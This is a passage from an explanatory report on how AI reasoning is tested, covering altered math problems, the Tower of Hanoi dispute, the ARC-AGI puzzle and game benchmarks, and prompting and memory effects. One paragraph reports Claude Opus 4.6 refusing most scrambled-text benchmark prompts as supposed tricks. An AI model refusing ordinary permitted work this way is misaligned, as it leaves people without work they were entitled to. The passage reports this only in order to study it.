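The four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. The drop shows that the models' scores on ordinary sums were a poor guide to how they would add in an unfamiliar setting. It doesn't show that they couldn't add, because people who have used base 10 all their lives would also make more mistakes in base 9.

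A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) made smaller changes. It turned 100 of the GSM8K word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the model's scores on the new sets, as one would expect if some of the originals had been in the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop from the original questions to the new sets was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for small models such as Gemma2-9B.

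Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized the variation between sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst results were more than 12 percentage points apart, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the rest, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically be about 18 points apart. The higher scores on the original questions are better evidence, although all the models answered the same hundred originals, which may have been a little easier than their variants.

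In the best-known result, accuracy fell by up to 65% when problems included a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. For example, a problem about how many pages a girl reads in a week might mention that 12 of them have pictures. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps they had seen in training. A less damning explanation is that school problems rarely include useless information, so training on them could teach a model to use every number it finds. Even so, this habit would be a serious handicap with new problems, which seldom include only the relevant facts.

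### How later models do on altered problems

Stronger models no longer show much of this weakness. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 100 problems, adding misspellings, paraphrases, padding and irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the unaltered problems right. With irrelevant sentences added, it scored 97% on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was equally steady, at about 94%. The older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%.

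All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, such as a box containing minus three eggs. The three larger models pointed out the problem only 7–8% of the time, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt included an instruction to return a number, which may have made objections less likely, but that can't be the whole explanation, because under the same prompt they declined to answer more than 90% of the questions that left out essential information.

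Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried harder problems and stranger changes. They took the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems letter by letter. When the text needed decoding, they also gave the model the rule for decoding it. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while Nemotron-7B, a small model that anyone can download, lost 53%.

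Scrambling does not rule out memorisation, however, because a model that decodes the text can still give a memorised answer to the original problem. Changing the numbers, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, guards against memorisation but doesn't test whether a model can handle an odd presentation. A tester has to make both kinds of change to rule out both memorisation and reliance on a familiar presentation.

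Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost as much as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. Judged on average accuracy alone, it would look about as fragile as a much smaller model.

### Apple's collapsing puzzles

A low score can also be misleading. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a model whose score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25, after further training. The model had often written the correct answer but then kept writing, because the training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. Trained on the same data with that signal restored, the model scored 66,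 higher than before the extra training.

One well-known dispute over a failure is about *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple. They distrusted mathematics exams because models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while people had done better. This suggested that the older questions had leaked into the training data. They instead used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and checked every move with a program.

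In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg can hold disks along the way. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

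Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. The collapse began at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and mostly at three pairs in the river crossing, which need only 11 moves. Close to the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop "generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

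Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the river crossings were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so the models had received zeros on puzzles that have no solution.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that the models had to list the whole solution so far at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. After readers objected, Lawsen recalculated with about 10 tokens per move and a single list, and the limit rose to 12 or 13 disks, well past the collapse. Lawsen then argued that models stop before they have to, citing one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

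When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although there were few trials. This is weak evidence of problem-solving, because the program is a standard exercise and Shojaee and colleagues say that solutions to it are probably in the training data.

Later experiments are evidence against output length as the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They made only ten attempts at each size, so even ten failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025),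 which also reran the puzzle, no answer reached the length limit.

Shojaee and colleagues replied to their critics in a revised version of the paper. They dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 disks. They also reported that the first mistake came at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, long before a model could have reached its output limit.

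### An ordinary explanation for a sudden collapse

A sharp fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and one wrong move spoils the solution. The table shows the chance of a perfect run for two imaginary solvers whose accuracy per move never changes.

| Disks | Moves needed | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate per move |
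|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The 99% solver seems to collapse at about eight disks, although its accuracy on each move is the same as with five. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers evidence that something like this happens in real models. The experiment asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched a build-up of small random errors. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and it also describes errors on the Tower of Hanoi as compounding with each added disk.

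A fixed error rate per move doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, so larger puzzles seem to have made each move less reliable. Random token selection doesn't fully explain the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness from DeepSeek-R1, it failed at eight disks, where it had previously solved 18% of the puzzles.

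So part of the original finding still holds. Reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably carry out a long series of moves, even with the procedure in the prompt and enough room for the answer. The failures on three-pair river crossings also still count, because those puzzles are short and solvable, but they seem to reflect a weakness of particular models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable crossings for a two-person boat, which include the three-pair puzzle. The number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty, since the same model managed 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few routes work.

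The broader conclusion about problem-solving is not justified. The Tower of Hanoi is an excellent test of whether a model can write out 255 correct moves unaided, and a failure is strong evidence that it can't. But *d* is low for the claim that a model can find solutions to new kinds of problem, because a good problem-solver with a small error rate would probably fail too. The puzzle requires hardly any discovery once the player knows the procedure, and giving the models that procedure made no difference to their scores.

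### What a fair test needs

If the test compares models with people, both need the same instructions and practice, as Lampinen's experiment with nested sentences showed. They also need comparable equipment. A person who plays the Tower of Hanoi with real disks can always see where the disks are, whereas a model that writes out its moves has to keep track of their positions. To make the comparison fair, the tester could have the person dictate the moves without a board, or give the model the current position after each move.

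Altering a test problem helps to expose memorised answers, but it may also introduce a new difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at these. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which models at the time did badly without a tool. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. To settle such a dispute, a tester would have to measure counting ability separately.

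Somebody also has to confirm that every question has an answer. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues had a person review any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The same rule would have flagged the impossible river crossings in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which several of the same researchers wrote the following year. Golsefid used automatic checks, which rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidate questions.

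When a model fails, testers can find out where it went wrong. *LEAD* (2026) describes experiments that give the model the best strategy for a puzzle and require it to write down its move and the resulting position. Testers can then tell whether the model chose a bad move or chose a good one but recorded the new position incorrectly.

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, extend this idea to tasks with pictures and video. They split 10 complex tasks into 46 steps and recorded which steps depended on which. They then tested 12 models on each step three times: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with wrong ones. If a model fails a step without help but succeeds when given correct earlier answers, the fault lay in an earlier step. If it still fails, it probably can't do the step itself.

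On the reasoning tasks, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72% when the models received correct answers to the earlier steps, so more than half of the apparent reasoning errors came from earlier mistakes, such as misreading the picture. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three-quarters of the errors remained. Often one correct answer was enough to improve accuracy. In one task, supplying a single step raised it from 27% to 65%, though that step wasn't the one the models found hardest on its own.

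On the reasoning tasks, though, 10 of the 12 models also improved when the earlier answers were wrong, so part of the benefit must have come from seeing which steps the task involved. That help matters much more in a test of general problem-solving than in a test of whether a model can perform a particular step, because working out which steps to take is a large part of solving a new problem, and here the testers had already done it.

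## Can tests built from unfamiliar problems measure general ability?

A test of general problem-solving has to use problems that the system could not have practised and leave the system to work out the steps. The best-known attempt at such a test is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and an annual competition.

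The tasks require very little knowledge, so broad knowledge gives a system no advantage. Each task follows its own rule, so solving one reveals little about the next. The foundation keeps secret the tasks that count towards official scores. Since the second version, ordinary people have also tried every task before it goes into the test, to check that it can be solved. This rules out the objection Lawsen raised about Apple's river crossings, that a machine failed because the question was impossible.

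### Puzzles made of coloured squares

In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to pick out a coloured checkerboard from a grey background. The test-taker gets two attempts to produce an answer with every cell right. The tasks require only knowledge that most children have by the age of four, such as that objects hold together, that one thing can be inside another, and how to count.

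A typical task takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and five minutes in ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores for ordinary people, with the average online worker solving 77% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and the average participant scoring 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all.

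Language models solved almost none of these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the hidden tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) interprets this as a change in kind. It argues that earlier models could only retrieve and apply routines they had learned, whereas o3 could combine them into a new routine for an unfamiliar task, probably by searching through many possible lines of reasoning. ARC Prize acknowledged that this explanation of how o3 worked was speculation.

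OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. This was legitimate, because those tasks exist to teach the format, but the foundation hadn't tested a version without this training and couldn't tell how much it had helped. Even with the larger amount of computing, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, which people find straightforward. The foundation concluded that o3 was not AGI and suggested that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test.

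ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format but required longer chains of reasoning. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, well above the average person's score.

### The colour code

Part of that rise may have come from familiarity with the format. The puzzle files store each colour as a number, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model only the numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or any colour code. The model's written reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Its training data evidently included enough ARC-AGI material for it to recognise the puzzles from a grid of digits.

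A model trained on much of the internet would probably pick up the colour code from the public tasks, which have been online since 2019, so knowing the code isn't evidence that the model had seen the hidden tasks. But the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, and *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report on the third version, explains how a developer could exploit this. A model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After training on millions of these puzzles, the model may find little that is new in a hidden task, even if nobody has leaked it.

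Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened to both early versions, whether or not anyone intended it, but they can't say how much it raised the scores. Practice alone was clearly not enough for a high score in 2025, because that year's winning team had trained its model on a very large number of artificial puzzles and still scored only 24%. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore shows that a system can find new rules in a format it may know very well. It is weaker evidence of how the system would cope with a new kind of problem.

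### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Not every game uses all of these controls. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with its next action.

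In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player then has to work out that the goal is to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

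The designers also wanted every game to be new, which they checked by writing programs that solved the games. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If each separate solution takes 100 lines, the pair fails only if 100 lines or fewer are enough for both games, which would be unusual unless the games were nearly the same. Two games could share half their code and still pass. The check therefore catches near-duplicates well but doesn't show that the games are very different. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games, but the report doesn't describe any measurement of it.

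To keep players from winning by luck, the test's designers also had software play the games at random. They set the limit at one random win in 10,000 tries per level, with some leeway for the easy first levels.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. Because of what had happened with the grid puzzles, it made the hidden games harder than the public ones and built them largely around different mechanics. Training a model on the public games, or on imitations of them, therefore helps less than before.

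### How well people play

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants earned $115–140 plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and it was eligible for the test only if at least two of them finished every level.

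The foundation describes the result as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that most people who try a game finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the number of attempts and successes for each public game. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished another. Across all the public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. The hidden games are harder, so the rate for them is probably lower.

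The foundation compares the number of actions a model uses on each level with the median for people who finished that level. People who got stuck are left out, so the comparison becomes more demanding on later levels, which only the better players reach. An earlier scoring method used the second-best player, but the foundation found that one lucky choice could then decide a player's score.

### How the scoring works

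A model's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it needs. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing the games, gives the score for one game as:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + L},\ \frac{s_1 + 2s_2 + \dots + k s_k}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}\right) \quad \text{where } s_l = \min\left\{(h_l/a_l)^2,\ 1.15\right\}$$

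*L* is the number of levels in the game and *k* is the number the model finished. For level *l*, *s* is the model's score, *h* is the number of actions the typical successful person used and *a* is the number the model used. Because *h/a* is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit. Each level is weighted by its number, *l*, so the fifth level is worth five times as much as the first. The overall result is the average across all the games.

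Suppose a game has five levels, and a model finishes the first three using 1, 2 and 4 times as many actions as the person.

| Level | Weight | Actions compared with the person | Score for the level | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the same | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | twice as many | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | four times as many | 1/16 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
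| Total | 15 | | | 1.6875 |

The model's score is 1.6875 divided by 15, or 11.25%, although it finished three of the five levels. The first half of the formula caps the score here at 6/15, or 40%. Without this cap, a model that used unusually few actions on the early levels could partly make up for never finishing the later ones. The 1.15 limit restricts the extra credit for beating the person on any single level, in case the model finds a shortcut the designers missed.

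Low scores are therefore hard to interpret without more detail. A model that finished every level of every game but always took three times as many actions as the person would score only 11%. Another model could get the same score by playing a few games perfectly and failing the rest.

### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among commercial models, with 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better.

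To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 records of those two models playing the public games and described the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models usually noticed what each key did but failed to work out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the bucket in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

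Even a success could give the false impression that the model understood the rules, if a tester looked only at one level. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept the same assumption and never recovered.

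Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best official ARC-AGI-3 score by July was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes much of the low score to memory settings. Whatever the cause, scoring 7.8% on simple games was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve hard new problems.

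Then, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% under one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the second harness and the longest reasoning, it took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports these results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also describes the compact shorthand Astra developed for its notes on each game. In about half a line, one entry recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Opus 4.7 had seen what individual keys did, but Astra also worked out how the parts of a game fitted together.

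The scores kept rising, and by December a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with OpenAI's memory features, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%.

### What the designers got wrong

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a model that could finish a game would still need much more trial and error, and so more actions, than a person. This was true of programs that search blindly but not of the best language models. ARC Prize now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which a model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

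Counting actions was still useful because a program that tried everything could finish some levels, but not in half as many actions as a person. However, the count doesn't measure the effort behind each action. At the setting that scored 99.9%, Astra's run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus if they finished. If "as efficiently as a human" includes money, Astra was much less efficient than a human, although it needed less experience of each game.

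The foundation's April report also made a broader claim, that reasoning models do well only in areas their training has covered, and only if answers can be checked automatically during that training. People, by contrast, can reason about things they know little about. The games were supposed to expose this difference. Five months later Astra had nearly completed them, so either the theory was too pessimistic or this kind of game had become one of the areas covered by training.

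Vahdati and colleagues made a similar argument from the grid puzzles. They compared 82 approaches and found that every type of system, from hand-written programs to neural networks, scored two to three times lower on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, than on the first. They took this as a sign that the systems were fundamentally limited in combining rules. That view is hard to maintain now that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 has risen from 24% to 91% in a year. A more modest explanation is that the second version was harder and nobody had worked on it for long.

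### Could practice explain the gains?

A developer could raise a model's score by training it on thousands of imitation games. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting, and its official leaderboard is meant only for systems without special preparation. But it can't inspect the training data of commercial models, and its analysis of Astra doesn't cover whether OpenAI used such games. The format was public, and people and programs had played the public games more than a million times within a few months of the launch.

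Practice on imitation games could not have given Astra the answers. To score 99.9%, it had to finish virtually every level of 55 hidden games, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public games. At most, the practice could have taught it how to investigate a game of this type, for example by trying each key once, noting what changes and looking for something that resembles a target.

That would be a real and fairly general skill, but it would have limits that the test can't reveal. Someone who has been through two hundred escape rooms still has to solve the next one herself. She will probably solve it faster than a beginner, but her success is weaker evidence than a beginner's that she could repair a boiler. Many of the human players had presumably played video games before, which gave them a similar advantage, so it would be unfair to require that a model have no relevant experience.

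The best evidence of how practice affects scores comes from changing the test format. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the games came out. Some of the difference is due to harsher scoring and the need to remember long sequences of moves. Still, if the first score had measured a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, we would expect more of that ability to carry over. A similar comparison for Astra would need a new kind of test that OpenAI had no chance to prepare for.

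In the 2026 competition, entries ran without internet access on limited hardware, and the winners had to publish their work. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85%, the level the foundation had set for its Grand Prize, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams took part in the two contests.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one of the strongest entries learns a game. The system uses an open language model that Frieder did not train on the test games. Agents running on the model try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on the one for ARC-AGI-2.

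So an openly available model can work out the rules of most of these games without having practised them. But Frieder designed the routine of guessing, testing and recording for this competition, and one submission in each contest used a model with extra training by trial and error. Some of the problem-solving was therefore Frieder's, which is why the foundation keeps scores like these off its official leaderboard. The scores are good evidence of what a model and a well-designed harness can do together, but weaker evidence that the model would organise its own investigation of something entirely different.

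### Small programs that score

Programs that can do very little else also solve some of the grid puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small language model. It starts with a guess at the answer and repeatedly improves it. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random parameters and learns from that puzzle alone, by looking for the most compact description of the examples. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

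Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that account for the examples, with the help of built-in detectors for simple patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each. The third-placed team in the 2025 competition had scored roughly the same on the hidden tasks. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard in 2026.

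None of these programs could hold a conversation or plan a journey. They make it more likely that a system without general ability will get a moderate score, so by Bayes' rule a score of 13% or even 35% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of general ability. A score of 35% would be much stronger evidence if it came from a model that had never seen a grid puzzle, because nobody would have fitted its design to the test.

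Chollet's definition can also be read as crediting the small programs with some of the ability the test measures, but over a very narrow range of tasks. CompressARC learns a new rule from about three examples with no previous practice, a kind of efficiency that large models lack. Case and Danger have also made a version of AlexNot that rediscovers known equations from noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business, so at least its search method isn't limited to puzzles made of coloured squares.

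More searching isn't enough to solve the harder puzzles. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes another program without a neural network, which evolves candidate rules by mutation and selection. When it was allowed to search more on ARC-AGI-2, it found more rules that fitted the examples but solved no more of the tasks. The extra rules gave the wrong answer to the next case, like the complicated formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. A solver also needs to be good at judging which of the fitting rules is the intended one.

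Trial and error once worked on the games too. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then explored as much as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The games and scoring have changed since, so this figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but it is another reason not to conclude much from a low score. It doesn't raise similar doubts about Astra's result, because exploring this way takes far more actions than a person needs.

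### Why a perfect score doesn't settle the matter

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it kept to this position after Astra's success. The games have a narrow format, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and every level has a definite end chosen by the designers. Problems outside the test often lack both features. A doctor may give two similar patients the same drug and see different results, and a company that wants to "improve morale" has no definite point at which it has succeeded.

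The foundation further limited what the games can test by keeping only those that at least two members of the public could finish, usually in well under half an hour. A system that completes them all has shown that it can work out small, regular worlds about as well as a capable person can in a few minutes, which is a substantial part of solving unfamiliar problems. It would take a different test to show whether the system could keep an investigation going for months or find a solution that no person had found.

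Chollet has proposed another criterion for AGI, which is that nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single test could establish this, because someone might always think of a new kind of task. However, the designers of the ARC-AGI series are finding it harder to keep the gap between people and AI open for long. Each version was easier for people than for the AI of its day, but the first lasted about five years before a model reached 85%, the second lasted about a year, and models nearly completed the third within six months. A weakness of the criterion is that designers could fail to think of such tasks because they lack imagination, rather than because AI has become general.

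The foundation plans to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal describes its target as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not only the application of known ones. This is closer to what Deutsch means by general intelligence, and it rules out the kind of fixed answer key he objected to, so the foundation will need some way to recognise a good invention. It may also have trouble finding such tasks that ordinary people can do in an afternoon at a test centre. Without them, it would lose the comparison with ordinary people that the first three versions depended on.

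## How much do instructions, memory and tools change what a system can do?

The simplest way to bring out an ability is to change the instructions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) started a model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step", let it write out some reasoning, and then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer. They did not retrain the model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI already offered to customers. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K problems.

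Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other openings, some of them deliberately useless. "It's a beautiful day" gave 13.1% on MultiArith and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, so extra words alone did not help. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. The single word "First," gave 77.3%, almost as much as the full sentence, presumably because it also commits the model to writing a sequence of steps. A model that answers at once has to do all the arithmetic before it produces its first token, while a model that writes down intermediate results can use them as input for the next step.

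The step-by-step sentence made little difference to one-step sums or to small models, and accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was failing to give a usable "yes" or "no". When Kojima and colleagues changed only the words that requested the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning. So on StrategyQA the step-by-step sentence had fixed the format of the answers and revealed no reasoning ability. The same change to the request raised the MultiArith score only to 22.7%, so the reasoning did help there.

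Kojima and colleagues took their results as a hint that simple prompts could extract broad cognitive abilities from a model. The best evidence for this is that the same one-sentence prompt, used unchanged for every task, also helped with working out dates and tracking shuffled objects.

### Translating a gain into training

A rise from 10% to 41% on one test is hard to compare with a rise from 60% to 70% on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

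To calculate the gain from a technique, a researcher tests a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, first without the technique and then with it. She then estimates *C′*, the amount of computing needed to train a model of the same family to reach the higher score without the technique. The gain is *C′*/*C*.

Google trained two PaLM models, one with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion, on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computing to train. On the GSM8K math benchmark, the smaller model did better with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in its prompt than the larger one did without them. The examples therefore gave a compute-equivalent gain of at least about 9. Each answer took up to ten times as much computing to produce because it was longer, but the method required no extra training.

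Measuring a technique's benefit by the increase in training computing needed to match it can mislead, because the result depends on how much more training would have helped. Suppose a technique adds 10 points to a score. If a tenfold increase in training computing would also add 10 points, the gain is 10. If each tenfold increase would add only 2 points, matching the technique would take five of them, so the gain is 100,000 for the same 10-point improvement. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics test, Davidson and colleagues' formula gave 1.2 million, and they concede that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

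More training tends to improve performance on almost everything, whereas most techniques are narrower. So if a technique raises a model's score on one test as much as nine times the training computing would, the model is still not equivalent to one trained with that much computing. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. But Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

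### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember

Memory can matter as much as instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI examined records of its play and traced much of the low score to the official harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each reply. The harness kept the replies but discarded the reasoning after every move. Thirty moves into a game, the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses that had led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

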